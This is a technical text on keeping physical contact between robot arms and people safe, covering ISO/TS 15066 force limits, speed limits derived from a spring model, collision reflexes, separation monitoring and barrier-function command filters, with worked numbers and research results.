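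A limit on contact force is attractive because it depends little on understanding the situation. It works the same way whether the arm is heading for a face because of a broken sensor, a wrong guess about the user's goal, or a slip of the user's hand on the joystick. It also changes which robots count as fast, since an arm too weak and slow to injure anyone does not count as fast, however late its supervisor reacts.

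According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the part of the robot standard for manufacturers, puts very weak robots that pose no significant hazard in a separate class, with lower demands on their control systems. But most industrial robots have to be strong enough to lift substantial loads. An arm that can raise 10 kg can push upwards with about 100 N when its gripper is empty, and often harder in other directions. Designers have to limit the force of these robots by other means.

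### Free and clamped body parts

The force a person can tolerate depends on whether the body part can move away. It can in a transient contact, such as a robot arm knocking someone's elbow aside, but not in a quasi-static contact, such as a gripper pressing a hand against a table. A wheelchair user whose head rests against a headrest also cannot recoil much, so a feeding arm that presses on her face could clamp her head against the headrest.

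ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, set limits for both cases. It describes four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. The robot can stop while a person is near, let her guide it by hand, or adjust its speed to its distance from her. The fourth, power and force limiting, allows a moving robot to touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below the limits for that part of the body.

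According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), the limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Pain usually begins well before injury, so limits based on pain leave a safety margin. For transient contacts of less than half a second, the specification doubles the limits, except for the skull, forehead and face. The back of the hand, for example, may receive up to 280 N during the first half second and up to 140 N after that.

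Force and pressure need separate limits because the same force does more damage on a small area. A sharp tool can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a flat hand. Contact with a broad, padded surface usually reaches the force limit first, while contact with a narrow edge usually reaches the pressure limit first.

The specification states that its data are limited. The Mainz study measured slow pressing, so the limits for impacts are extrapolated, although Zanella and colleagues consider the doubling consistent with biomechanical evidence. The choice of healthy adults matters more for assistive robots. A force that a factory worker would barely notice may injure someone with fragile skin or brittle bones, and someone with reduced sensation may not feel pain in time to complain.

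### From technical specification to standard

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the part of the robot standard that covers complete applications, took over this material. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe the specification as fully absorbed, while ISO writes that the new edition incorporates most of the specification's requirements. The force and pressure limits moved unchanged into Annex M.

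That annex is informative, meaning it offers non-binding guidance. But the binding text refers to it and, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, also requires contact forces and pressures to be measured. The installer must therefore show that the finished application, including the gripper and the workpiece, stays within the annex's limits. The instruction handbook must state the limits, the contact areas and the effective masses used.

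Since 7 September 2026, the European versions of both parts have been harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. According to IBF Solutions, if a manufacturer follows them, the machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. The standard does not cover feeding arms, so their makers can use its numbers but do not get this presumption.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

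A controller cannot wait for the force to reach 280 N and then decide to have moved more slowly. The specification therefore converts each force limit into a speed limit that applies before contact. It treats the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed *v*, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness *k*. The calculation has four steps:

1. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is *v* × m_R / (m_R + m_H).
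2. By then the two masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μ*v*², where μ, the reduced mass, follows from 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.
3. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores the energy *F*²/2*k*.
4. If all the lost energy is in the spring, then ½μ*v*² = *F*²/2*k*, and so *v* = *F*/√(*k*μ).

Substituting the force limit for *F* gives the highest permissible speed. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) notes that the specification assumes a fully inelastic contact, in which the two bodies do not rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that the result still holds for real collisions, which involve some rebound, because the force peaks when the spring is most compressed and any rebound comes later.

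Treating tissue as a linear spring is a more serious simplification, because real tissue usually stiffens as it is compressed and a single value of *k* can only approximate it. The model also ignores energy lost to friction, which makes it overestimate the contact force, and any push from the motors during the impact, which can make it underestimate the force.

The specification allows the robot's effective mass to be estimated as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts that carries 2 kg has an effective mass of 12 kg. The table applies the formula to this arm, taking the effective mass of a hand as 0.6 kg. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* gives the stiffness and force limits for the hand, and *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives those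 for the chest and face. The speeds and times are results of the linear-spring model, not measurements.

| Body part | Stiffness | Effective mass | Force limit, free / clamped | Highest speed if free | Time to peak force if free | Highest speed if clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 280 N / 140 N | 1.35 m/s | 4 ms | 0.15 m/s |
| Chest | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 280 N / 140 N | 0.58 m/s | 30 ms | 0.26 m/s |
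| Face | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 65 N / 65 N | 0.13 m/s | 10 ms | 0.07 m/s |

The time to peak force is (π/2)√(μ/*k*), a quarter of the oscillation period of two masses joined by a spring. The speeds for clamped body parts are calculated from the lower force limit, with the body part treated as immovable, so μ equals m_R.

A free hand tolerates a faster robot than a chest does, even though the hand is stiffer, because it is light and the arm pushes it away. At 1.35 m/s, the arm carries about 11 J of kinetic energy. The hand absorbs only about 0.5 J, and the arm keeps most of the rest and continues to move. With a table behind the hand, the same arm at the same speed would produce about 1,280 N in this model, more than four times the limit. A speed of 1.35 m/s is therefore safe only if the designer can be sure that nothing will trap the hand.

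Zanella and colleagues argue that, for quasi-static contact, the specification lowers the force limit but still calculates the permitted speed as if the body part could move. For the hand in this example, that method would permit 0.68 m/s instead of 0.15 m/s. The difference is largest for light body parts such as hands, which are also among the easiest to trap.

The face has the strictest limit, and the common rule of thumb that any contact below 0.25 m/s is safe does not hold there. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that the final draft of ISO 10218-2 included this rule in a reduced-speed mode. In the linear model, the 12 kg arm moving at that speed would hit a face with about 123 N, nearly twice the limit. IBF Solutions lists 250 mm/s only as the highest permitted setting for reduced speed, so the designer can choose a lower one.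 The feeding arm in the earlier examples, which moved at 0.25 m/s, would need to slow down by about half even for a user who can pull her head back.

### When the motors keep pushing

The speed limits for clamped body parts assume that the arm coasts into the person. If the motors are still following their programmed path, the controller instead pushes harder when the arm meets resistance. An arm that holds its speed at 250 mm/s against a clamped chest compresses it by 5.6 mm in about 22 ms, at which point the force reaches the 140 N limit. A clamped hand is stiffer and would reach the same limit in about 7.5 ms.

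In the half second the earlier example allowed for a person's response, the arm would advance another 12.5 cm if nothing stopped it. No spring model applies to a chest at that depth. In practice, the force would rise until it reached the motors' maximum or something gave way. The robot therefore has to limit both its speed and the sustained force of its motors without waiting for the operator.

### Estimating the robot's effective mass

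Half the moving mass plus the payload is easy to calculate, but the real effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the contact. A nearly straight arm that pushes along its own length presents much more mass than the same arm swinging sideways. The more exact formula is

m(**u**) = 1 / (**u**ᵀ *J* *M*⁻¹ *J*ᵀ **u**)

where **u** is the direction of contact, *M* describes the inertia of all the joints in the current posture, and *J*, the Jacobian, relates the speeds of the joints to the speed of the contact point.

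Zanella and colleagues explain that the simple estimate is usually too high, which slows the robot more than necessary, but in some postures it is too low, which lets the robot move too fast. How much the error matters depends on the body part and whether it is clamped. Halving the effective mass of the 12 kg arm would raise the speed limit by about a third for a free chest but by only 2 per cent for a free hand, because the hand is much lighter than either arm. For a clamped body part, the limit would rise by about 40 per cent, because only the robot's mass counts.

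### Testing the formula with real collisions

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* reports 2,250 collisions between three robots and a measuring device that imitated the back of a hand. In some settings, the robots stayed within the force limits at up to four times the speed that the formula permits, so the formula can be very conservative. But the force also changed with the direction of impact, the robot's stop settings and its reaction to the collision, which the formula omits. The paper concludes that installers have to measure the force in the actual application, as the 2025 standard now requires.

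Padding reduced the peak force of transient collisions by about 40 per cent by storing some of the energy that would otherwise go into the hand. The paper's example pad can compress by 16 mm and has a stiffness of 3 N/mm, so it can store ½ × 3,000 × 0.016² = 0.38 J, while a hand that receives 140 N stores only 0.13 J. For a UR10e pressing on a clamped hand, the pad would double the calculated speed limit from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s.

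Padding needs no power, sensors or software, so it is one of the few protections that still work when all the robot's electronics have failed. But it protects people only from the parts of the robot it covers, and a gripper that has to hold a spoon or a screw usually has hard parts.

### How a robot limits and detects force

The simplest way to limit a robot's force is to limit the current in its motors, because an electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current. This works well against slow squeezing but is imprecise. An arm that has to hold a 10 kg load 1 m from its shoulder needs at least 98 N·m of torque there. When the arm is empty and points straight up, the same torque can push sideways with 98 N at the tip, or with 196 N halfway along. A limit low enough to keep the contact force low along the whole arm might leave it too weak to hold its load.

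Robot makers therefore combine several limits. On the UR10e, one of the stricter safety presets allows a tool force of 120 N, a power of 200 W and a momentum of 10 kg·m/s, compared with 250 N, 1,000 W and 100 kg·m/s in the least restrictive preset. The force limit addresses sustained pressing, while the momentum limit matters more for impacts because it restricts the product of the robot's moving mass and speed.

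Other robots measure the torque in each joint with a sensor between the gearbox and the next link. The controller subtracts the torque that gravity and the planned motion should produce, and the remainder must come from outside. In the soft-skin tests, the KUKA LBR iiwa stopped when this external torque exceeded 10 N·m. A push at a right angle to the arm reaches that threshold at 12.5 N if it is applied 0.8 m from the joint, but at 50 N if it is applied 0.2 m away. A force that points straight at the joint's axis produces no torque there, so only the sensors in other joints can detect it.

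A momentum observer estimates outside forces without having to measure acceleration, which is usually a noisy signal. It compares the momentum the robot has with the momentum it should have, given the known torques. For a single joint with inertia *I*, turning at speed ω from rest, and ignoring friction, the estimate *r* is

*r* = *K* × [*I*ω − ∫(τ_motor − τ_gravity + *r*) d*t*]

If a person pushes on the arm, the joint's momentum *I*ω departs from its expected value and the estimate *r* moves towards the torque of the push at a rate set by *K*. With *K* = 100 per second, *r* reaches 63 per cent of a sudden, constant push after 10 ms. An impact on a hand peaks after about 4 ms, when *r* would have reached only about a quarter of the true value. A larger *K* would make the estimate faster but would also amplify sensor noise, so the designer would have to raise the alarm threshold or accept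 false alarms.

The estimate also depends on correct settings. If an installer enters a payload that is 2 kg too light, the observer counts the missing weight as an outside force of about 20 N. The robot may then stop when nothing has touched it, and someone may be tempted to raise the threshold until the robot no longer stops for a real push of that size.

Some designers build the compliance into the joints. In a series-elastic joint, a spring sits between the gearbox and the link. The spring's deflection shows how much torque the joint transmits, and the spring softens impacts by separating the motor from the link. The softening effect can be large because a gearbox multiplies the motor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio. A small rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² behind a 100:1 gearbox adds 1 kg·m² to the joint, which feels like an extra 4 kg to someone hit half a metre from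 its axis. A soft spring keeps most of this inertia out of the first moments of a collision. But the link's own mass still adds to the impact, precise positioning becomes harder, and a compressed spring can release its energy suddenly and fling the link forward.

### What a robot's reflexes can achieve

A robot reflex is an automatic reaction to a detected contact. The arm may stop, back away, or go limp, with its motors supporting only its own weight so that the person can push it aside. In *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Škerlj and Haddadin (2026) tested how quickly an arm can start such a reaction. In a widely used open-source control system, switching between control programs took about 210 ms on average. They prepared all the programs in advance, so that switching meant little more than pointing the controller to a different one. This cut the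 average delay to 0.01 ms, and all 100 switches took less than 0.1 ms.

They then drove the arm into a rigid surface 30 times, at speeds between 0.09 and 0.26 m/s. The arm went limp when the estimated force exceeded 15 N, but relieving the force still took 0.122 ± 0.013 s. The arm spent almost all of that time detecting the contact, losing its momentum and moving off the surface, so an instantaneous switch would have made no noticeable difference. The gain over the 210 ms system still matters, because an arm that keeps pushing for another fifth of a second could badly hurt a trapped hand. A person would behave differently from a rigid surface, so the 0.122 s is not a prediction for human contact.

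Škerlj and Haddadin divide the impact into two phases. In the first, which lasts 10 to 20 ms, the force depends on the speed, mass and stiffness of the colliding bodies, and feedback control cannot soften its peak. In the second, slower phase, the arm may keep pressing or clamping, and a quick reaction helps. The linear model gives similar times for the first peak: 4 ms for a hand, 10 ms for a face and 30 ms for a chest. With a soft, heavy body part such as the chest, a very fast controller might begin to slow the arm before the peak, but not by much.

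The distinction goes back to crash tests that Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center began in the late 2000s. They had robots strike crash-test dummies and assessed the impacts using the car industry's injury measures. The impacts ended before the robot's collision detection could affect them. The tests also showed that once a robot is much heavier than a head that is free to move, adding more mass hardly makes the blow more severe, but adding speed does. The formula has the same property, since μ can never exceed the mass of the body part. If the body part is clamped, this protection is lost and a heavy robot becomes far more dangerous.

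Later measurements separate the two phases. *IROS 2022 Experiment Description* reports collisions between a Panda arm, a light research robot, and a device that imitated parts of the body. The experimenters compared nine reflexes, with ten trials for each combination of reflex, speed and body part. The table shows the peak force on the hardest surface, which represented the forehead.

| Speed | Peak force, average of the nine reflexes | Lowest and highest reflex |
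|---|---|---|
| 0.04 m/s | 18 N | 15–20 N |
| 0.08 m/s | 45 N | 40–47 N |
| 0.15 m/s | 88 N | 74–97 N |
| 0.25 m/s | 145 N | 139–150 N |

At 0.25 m/s, the choice of reflex changed the peak force by only a few newtons. From 0.08 m/s upwards, the peak rose almost in proportion to speed, as the formula predicts. The wider spread at 0.15 m/s probably came from the test set-up, not from some reflexes softening the blow. A reflex that stopped the arm and pulled it back after 100 ms had a peak of 76 N, while a plain stop had a peak of 96 N. The two should act identically until 100 ms, and the peak comes long before then.

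Half a second after contact at 0.25 m/s, an arm with a plain stop reflex was still pressing with about 50 N, because it had stopped with the surface compressed. With any of the other reflexes, about 1 N or less remained. An emergency stop also leaves the arm pressing on a person it has trapped, so a reflex that yields or backs away can be safer than the operator's stop button. However, an arm that backs away may hit something behind it.

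The experiment also shows that a robot's internal estimate of impact force can be far too low. The estimate peaked at 71 to 77 N, about half the 139 to 150 N that the external device measured. Installers therefore need an external measuring device to check whether an application stays within the limits.

### Limiting speed and mass before contact

No reaction is fast enough to affect the first force peak, so the robot's speed and effective mass must already be low enough before any possible contact. Reducing speed is more effective, since halving it halves the peak force, while halving the effective mass reduces the peak by at most 29 per cent.

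The effective mass is still worth reducing. Designers can use lighter links or place heavy motors near the base. An arm with seven joints can often reach the same point with its elbow in different positions, so the controller can choose the posture that has the least effective mass in the direction of a likely collision.

A designer can enforce the speed limit, whatever the planner does, by placing a filter between the planner and the motors. Zanella and colleagues review several kinds. A control barrier function checks each command and, if it would take the robot beyond a set limit on speed or energy, replaces it with the closest command that stays within the limit. The filter treats commands alike whether they come from a conventional program, a learning system or the user's joystick. This suits shared control, where no one can predict exactly what commands the person and software will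 produce together.

An energy tank limits how much energy the controller can add to the arm's motion. The controller may add energy only while the tank contains some, so to protect people, the designer must set the initial amount below what could hurt someone. Designers often use energy tanks to prove that a robot will remain stable when it touches unknown objects. A very large tank is enough for that proof, but it would let the robot strike someone with dangerous force. Even a small tank can release its energy too abruptly, so some designs also limit the power, which is how fast the tank releases energy.

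All these filters need accurate values for the arm's speed and mass, and they have to keep working when the planner fails. If the software that sends the arm towards a face also calculates its speed limit, a single fault can corrupt both the movement and the limit. The protection is more convincing when a separate safety controller enforces the limit, or when the arm's motors physically cannot exceed it.

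The designer also has to decide which contact to prepare for. If the robot cannot detect where people are or whether they can move away, Zanella and colleagues recommend assuming the worst case, which is normally a clamped face. That limits the 12 kg arm to 0.07 m/s. At that speed, the feeding arm would take a little over four seconds to move the cup the last 30 cm to the user's mouth. The user might not mind, but few factories would accept such a low speed for every movement.

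## The case for limiting motion before contact

A robot that must be harmless even when it clamps a person's face can move at only 0.07 m/s, although most of the time no one's face is near it. Designers can let it move faster if other limits keep it away from people or slow it down in time. These limits act on the robot's speed, position or distance from a person before contact. Like force limits, they do not depend on the operator reacting.

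### Stopping within a given distance

Suppose that a robot moving at speed *v* has to stop within a distance *d*. During a delay τ, in which a sensor detects the danger and the controller reacts, the robot keeps its speed and travels *v*τ. It then brakes with deceleration *a*. Braking takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/2*a*. The robot stops in time if

*v*τ + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*

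Solving for the speed gives

*v* ≤ √(*a*²τ² + 2*ad*) − *a*τ

In the earlier examples, the gap between the feeding arm and the face is *d* = 0.1 m. With *a* = 5 m/s², a robot whose control loop reacts within 10 ms can move at up to about 0.95 m/s and still stop within that gap. If the robot depends on a person who needs 0.5 s to respond, the limit is about 0.19 m/s, or about one fifth of that speed.

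Better brakes help much only when the delay is short. Doubling the deceleration to 10 m/s² would raise the permitted speed by about 39 per cent if the local loop triggers the stop, but by only 2 per cent if the person does.

The rule assumes that the robot does not speed up during the delay, but some faults make it accelerate. If a fault accelerates an arm at 10 m/s² from 0.25 m/s, a local loop with a 10 ms delay starts braking it at 0.35 m/s and stops it after 1.5 cm. After half a second, the arm would in theory be moving at more than 5 m/s and would need over 4 m to stop. In practice, it would reach the end of its range or hit something before anyone had responded.

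### Safety-rated speed and position limits

A safety-rated limit runs separately from the motion program, in a part of the control system that the manufacturer has designed and verified to have a stated, very low rate of dangerous failure. Typically, two channels read the joint sensors independently. If they disagree, or if either measures a speed above the limit, the safety controller stops the robot.

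ISO's 2025 robot standard covers monitored speed limits and several ways of restricting where a robot can go. A mechanical stop blocks the joint. An electromechanical device, such as a limit switch, stops the motion when the joint reaches it. Software can stop the motion at any position the installer chooses. The permitted space can also change during the work, for instance when a worker has to load one side of the cell.

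A software position limit must leave room for the robot to stop. If an arm approaches a virtual plane at 0.5 m/s and the safety controller reacts only when the arm crosses it, the arm overshoots by 3 cm with the delay and deceleration used above. The installer can place the plane 3 cm further out or set a lower speed limit near it. For a feeding arm, a plane 5 cm in front of the user's face would stop the spoon there, and the user would lean forward to eat. This would suit only users who can lean forward and otherwise keep their heads still.

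Speed and position limits have few ways to fail because they rely on the robot's measurements of its own joints and need no camera. Those measurements cannot detect people, however, so the limits do not protect someone who walks into the space where the robot is allowed to move.

### Virtual walls in surgery

In some robots for knee and hip replacement, such as Stryker's Mako, the surgeon and the robot hold the cutting tool together. The surgeon moves it by hand, and the arm follows with little resistance inside a region she planned from a scan before the operation. At the edge of that region, the motors push back, and it feels as if the tool had hit a wall. She can still slide the tool along that boundary or pull it away.

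Response speed matters here because ligaments and blood vessels lie close to the cut. A saw that slips at 0.1 m/s travels 5 cm in half a second, so no surgeon could react in time to stop it.

The simplest virtual wall is a computed spring. If the tool is a distance *x* beyond the boundary, the motors push back with a force *Kx*, where *K* is the stiffness of the wall. A surgeon who leans on a wall of 20 N/mm with 40 N sinks 2 mm into it. A stiffer wall would be more accurate, but the controller measures the position only at intervals, and between measurements the force is slightly out of date. If the wall is too stiff, the tool starts to buzz against it. For a plain spring, a standard condition for avoiding this is

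*K* ≤ 2*b*/*T*

where *b* is the natural damping in the arm and *T* is the time between measurements. With *b* = 10 N·s/m and a measurement every millisecond, the limit is 20 N/mm. With a measurement every 10 ms it falls to 2 N/mm, and the same 40 N would push the tool 20 mm through the wall.

The wall also has to be in the right place. The system tracks markers fixed to the patient's bones, and if a marker shifts by 2 mm, the wall shifts with it. The arm also enforces whatever boundary the surgeon approved, even if the plan is bad.

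### Keeping a distance from people

Speed and separation monitoring protects people who move about. Sensors measure the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance becomes too short. ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the minimum distance. For a robot at constant speed it is

*S* = *v*_h(*T*_r + *T*_s) + *v*_r*T*_r + *B* + *C* + *Z*

The terms are as follows:

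- *v*_h(*T*_r + *T*_s) is how far the person walks towards the robot while the system reacts (*T*_r) and the robot brakes (*T*_s). Unless the system measures the person's speed, the designer assumes 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.
- *v*_r*T*_r is how far the robot travels towards the person before it starts to brake.
- *B* is the robot's braking distance.
- *C* is the intrusion allowance, which covers how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
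- *Z* covers the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The table applies the formula to a robot that reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 5 m/s², with an intrusion allowance of 0.10 m and position errors totaling 0.06 m. These values are all illustrative.

| Robot speed | Person's approach | Robot before braking | Braking | Allowances | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
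| 0.25 m/s | 0.24 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | 0.16 m | 0.43 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.05 m | 0.03 m | 0.16 m | 0.56 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.16 m | 0.84 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m | 0.16 m | 1.56 m |

In each row, the person's approach contributes more than any other term. Slower braking increases the required distance because the robot travels farther before stopping and the person has more time to walk into it. If a supervisor with a stop button replaced the sensor, and her response and the signal took a total of 0.52 s, the robot moving at 1 m/s would need a distance of 1.93 m instead of 0.84 m.

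This method stops being useful when a robot has to work very close to a person. In this example, even a robot that barely moves needs 0.32 m of separation, because the person could walk 0.16 m during the reaction time and the allowances stay the same. A feeding arm has to come closer than that to do its job. Factory workers can stay out of the robot's way for most of a shift, but a user who wants the robot to touch her needs another form of protection.

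A person startled by a robot may also jerk a hand towards it much faster than the walking pace of 1.6 m/s that the formula assumes. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, looked for approach speeds that would avoid this. While 29 participants worked through a quiz on a tablet, a robot arm approached to within 0 to 25 cm of the tablet, at 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in another. Two observers coded videos of the participants for signs of startle and surprise. The researchers used the results to derive a speed limit that falls as the robot gets closer to the person. In a small follow-up test, the limit prevented involuntary movements in five of six cases. It could make people less likely to move faster than the formula assumes, but it is a research method, not a safety-rated function.

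### Filtering commands with a barrier function

In shared control, users often want to work right beside an obstacle, so a monitor that stops the robot whenever it comes too close would be tiresome. A command filter based on a control barrier function instead changes the user's command only as much as needed to keep the robot within its safety limits.

In one dimension, let *h* be the distance between the tool and a boundary that the designer has placed a safe margin in front of the obstacle. The tool is safe as long as *h* ≥ 0, and all the positions that satisfy this form the safe set. The filter requires that

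d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. When the tool moves towards the boundary at speed *v*, the distance shrinks at that rate, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ α*h*. If the operator commands the speed *v*_op, the smallest change that satisfies the condition is to send

*v* = min(*v*_op, α*h*)

With α = 5 per second, an operator who commands 0.5 m/s with the joystick gets that speed until the tool is 10 cm from the boundary. At 4 cm she gets 0.2 m/s, and at 1 cm she gets 0.05 m/s. However long she pushes, the remaining distance shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. If she pulls back, *v*_op is negative and the filter does not change her command.

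The designer has to choose α to suit the robot. A larger α lets the tool approach faster but then brakes it harder, with a deceleration of up to α*v*. An arm that can brake at 5 m/s² and moves at up to 1 m/s can therefore use an α of at most 5 per second. At a distance of 10 cm, this setting allows 0.5 m/s. The filter is slower than the stopping rule, which would allow 0.95 m/s with a 10 ms delay, but its approach is smoother.

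*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general form. At every step, the controller calculates the command that meets the condition with the smallest squared difference from the original. This optimisation problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve for an arm in well under a millisecond. With several obstacles there are several conditions. If the operator moves the tool at 0.3 m/s towards a flat wall and 0.4 m/s along it, a filter that corrects the tool's velocity at the boundary removes the 0.3 m/s and keeps the 0.4 m/s.

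The result resembles the surgical wall, but the operator of a remote arm may feel nothing when the filter intervenes. Unless a display or a force on the joystick signals the intervention, the arm seems not to follow her commands.

### A filter on a teleoperated humanoid

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested such a filter on a Unitree G1, a small humanoid. An operator with a virtual-reality headset moved the robot's arms to operate one of two neighbouring safety switches, using a tool on its right wrist, without touching the other. The switches were not live, but in a real substation, hitting the wrong one could cut off customers or energise a line on which someone is working.

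Before each series, the system used the robot's head camera to build a model of the scene, with boxes for the walls and the switch the operator had not chosen. It left out the chosen switch because the tool had to touch it. About 50 times a second, the filter checked each command and kept the tool at least 5 cm from the boxes. It let the distance to this boundary shrink by no more than 35 per cent per cycle. If the operator kept pushing inwards at the boundary, the arm returned to its starting position and waited for her to authorise it again.

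In 12 rounds, with the robot standing in one of two positions, the operator worked the chosen switch ten times. Both failures came when she changed to the other switch and the arm could not reach it properly from where the robot stood. After each attempt she deliberately steered towards the wrong switch, but the robot never operated it. The arm withdrew by itself in 11 of the 12 rounds. The filter altered 8 per cent of the commands at one position and 27 per cent at the other, which was closer to the wall.

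The commanded distance never fell below 50.00 mm. The arm lagged slightly behind its commands and came as close as 49.04 mm. Liu and colleagues calculated both distances from the joint angles and the model of the scene. The distances therefore show that the arm obeyed the filter, but they do not measure how far the tool really was from the switch, which also depends on how accurately the camera placed the boxes.

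In the remaining round, the tool moved past the edge of a box into a position that the filter's geometry check could not handle. The arm froze for 61 seconds, until the operator asked for a manual return. Freezing caused no harm in this case, but a person had to recover the arm.

A separate simulation compared runs with and without a filter, which the hardware test did not do. The simulation's filter was more detailed and also controlled which finger could touch a button. With unfiltered teleoperation, the robot pressed the button in all nine runs but touched something it should not have in four. With the complete filter, it made no such contacts in nine runs. The results favour the filter, though some of the inputs were designed to provoke these errors.

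### What the guarantee depends on

The mathematical guarantee applies to a robot that moves exactly as commanded. Suppose the arm moves towards the boundary 0.05 m/s faster than commanded. With α = 5 per second, the one-dimensional filter then lets the tool settle 0.05/5 = 0.01 m past the boundary. The designer can keep the tool on the safe side by reducing the permitted speed by at least the size of the speed error.

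Lee and colleagues built this kind of reserve into their filter and tested it on a humanoid weighing about 100 kg. A user wearing virtual-reality equipment had the robot move paper cups into a basket past an obstacle and deliberately steered its hand towards the obstacle. With a larger reserve, the filter prevented a collision in all four trials. Changing only that setting, to a smaller reserve, led the robot to violate the limit in all three trials, by up to 8 cm. The limit applied to enlarged spheres around the hand and the obstacle, so the hand may not have touched the obstacle even when the spheres overlapped by 8 cm.

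In the simulations, the robot's parts were 20 per cent heavier than the controller assumed. A standard barrier function without a reserve prevented about half of the collisions, whatever the value of α. The version with a reserve prevented all of them at suitable settings, but when α was too high, the commands jittered near the boundary and collisions returned.

A digital controller also works in steps, while the condition on d*h*/d*t* applies continuously. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) placed a filter after the shared-control system blends the user's command with its own. The order matters because two safe commands can combine into an unsafe one. If the user steers left around a post and the controller steers right, the average leads straight into it.

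Guler and colleagues first had a simulated arm follow a path that deliberately clipped the edges of a shelf. The arm averaged 44 collisions per run without obstacle avoidance, 19 with a penalty for coming close to obstacles, and 17 with the barrier filter. The filter also made the contacts shorter and shallower. They attribute the remaining violations to the discrete steps and to the solver, which treats curved constraints as straight over each step.

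Ten people then used the simulated arm in virtual reality to put three cubes into a basket. In most conditions they succeeded in about 80 per cent of trials, with or without the filter. The differences were not statistically significant, although ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the filter. *Safe Bimanual Teleoperation with Language-Guided Collision Avoidance* (2025) reports a pilot study in which five participants used a two-armed robot. They had no collisions with the avoidance system active, while collisions occurred in four of five trials in a comparison condition.

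The sensors must keep up with anything that moves. In *From Perception to Assistance*, da Silva, Godoy and colleagues (2026) used a softer method on the arm of a Spot, a four-legged robot. Their controller weighs a penalty for possible collisions against a penalty for departing from the operator's command, so in principle a strong enough command could outweigh the collision penalty. In one test, the operator's commands would have put the robot's hand 6 cm inside a traffic cone, but the hand stayed at least 18 cm away.

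The controller ran 50 times a second but received a new obstacle map only twice a second. This makes no difference for stationary cones, but a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 80 cm between maps and would cross the 18 cm in 0.11 s. For moving obstacles, sensing therefore brings back the half-second delay, and the stopping rule again allows only about 0.19 m/s for a distance of 10 cm.

The same experiments show that avoiding collisions is not enough to complete a task. With collision avoidance alone, the arm made no unwanted contact, but the operator turned a valve in only two of five trials and moved a drill in two of five, mostly because she could not align the gripper. When the system also guided the hand towards the target, she succeeded in all ten trials.

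The brakes or motors have to deliver the deceleration that the designer assumed. Suppose a joint can apply 100 N·m beyond what it needs to hold the empty arm, and the arm has an inertia of 10 kg·m². The joint can decelerate at 10 rad/s², so a tool 1 m from it stops from 1 m/s within 5 cm. If the arm picks up 5 kg and is moving downwards, supporting the load uses 49 N·m of that torque and the inertia rises to 15 kg·m². The deceleration falls to 3.4 rad/s² and the stopping distance grows to almost 15 cm. A filter that limits only speed does not account for these changes, so the designer has to choose α for the heaviest load and the worst posture.

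Sometimes no command satisfies every condition, for instance when obstacles approach from both sides. The controller must then stop the arm or relax a limit. Lee and colleagues note that relaxing a limit is often a practical solution but may lose the guarantee.

Some dangers are also hard to express as a distance. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a filter learned from experience to predict whether a movement would spill an open bag of sweets. It overrode a teleoperator when he pulled the bag up sharply by its base, but only slowed him down when he moved it from side to side. Such a filter might one day stop a robot arm from pouring tea onto the table, which no force or speed limit can do. However, it protects only as well as it predicts, and a learned model of spilling is harder to check than a distance to a wall.

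### Research filters and certified functions

A safety-rated function and a research filter may both limit the speed of the same arm, but the evidence behind them is different. For safety functions, ISO's robot standard refers to ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, which cover control system reliability. ISO 13849-1 grades functions by performance level. Level d, which the previous edition of the robot standard generally required, means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. For a robot that runs 2,000 hours a year, that is less than one dangerous failure in 500 years, though a fleet of 10,000 could still have up to 20 a year.

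No laboratory could demonstrate a failure rate below one in a million hours by testing, because showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous operation. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the components, the share of faults that the system detects, and the number of independent channels. They must also follow strict software development procedures, because a programming error does not occur at random and would affect both channels if they ran the same code.

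The humanoid never operated the wrong switch in 12 rounds, but even if every round were an independent test, that result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 22 per cent per round. The control loop was also not guaranteed to finish within its 20 ms limit. It overran 461 times, once taking almost 37 ms. A certified function would need a proven upper bound on that time and a defined reaction whenever the system exceeded it.

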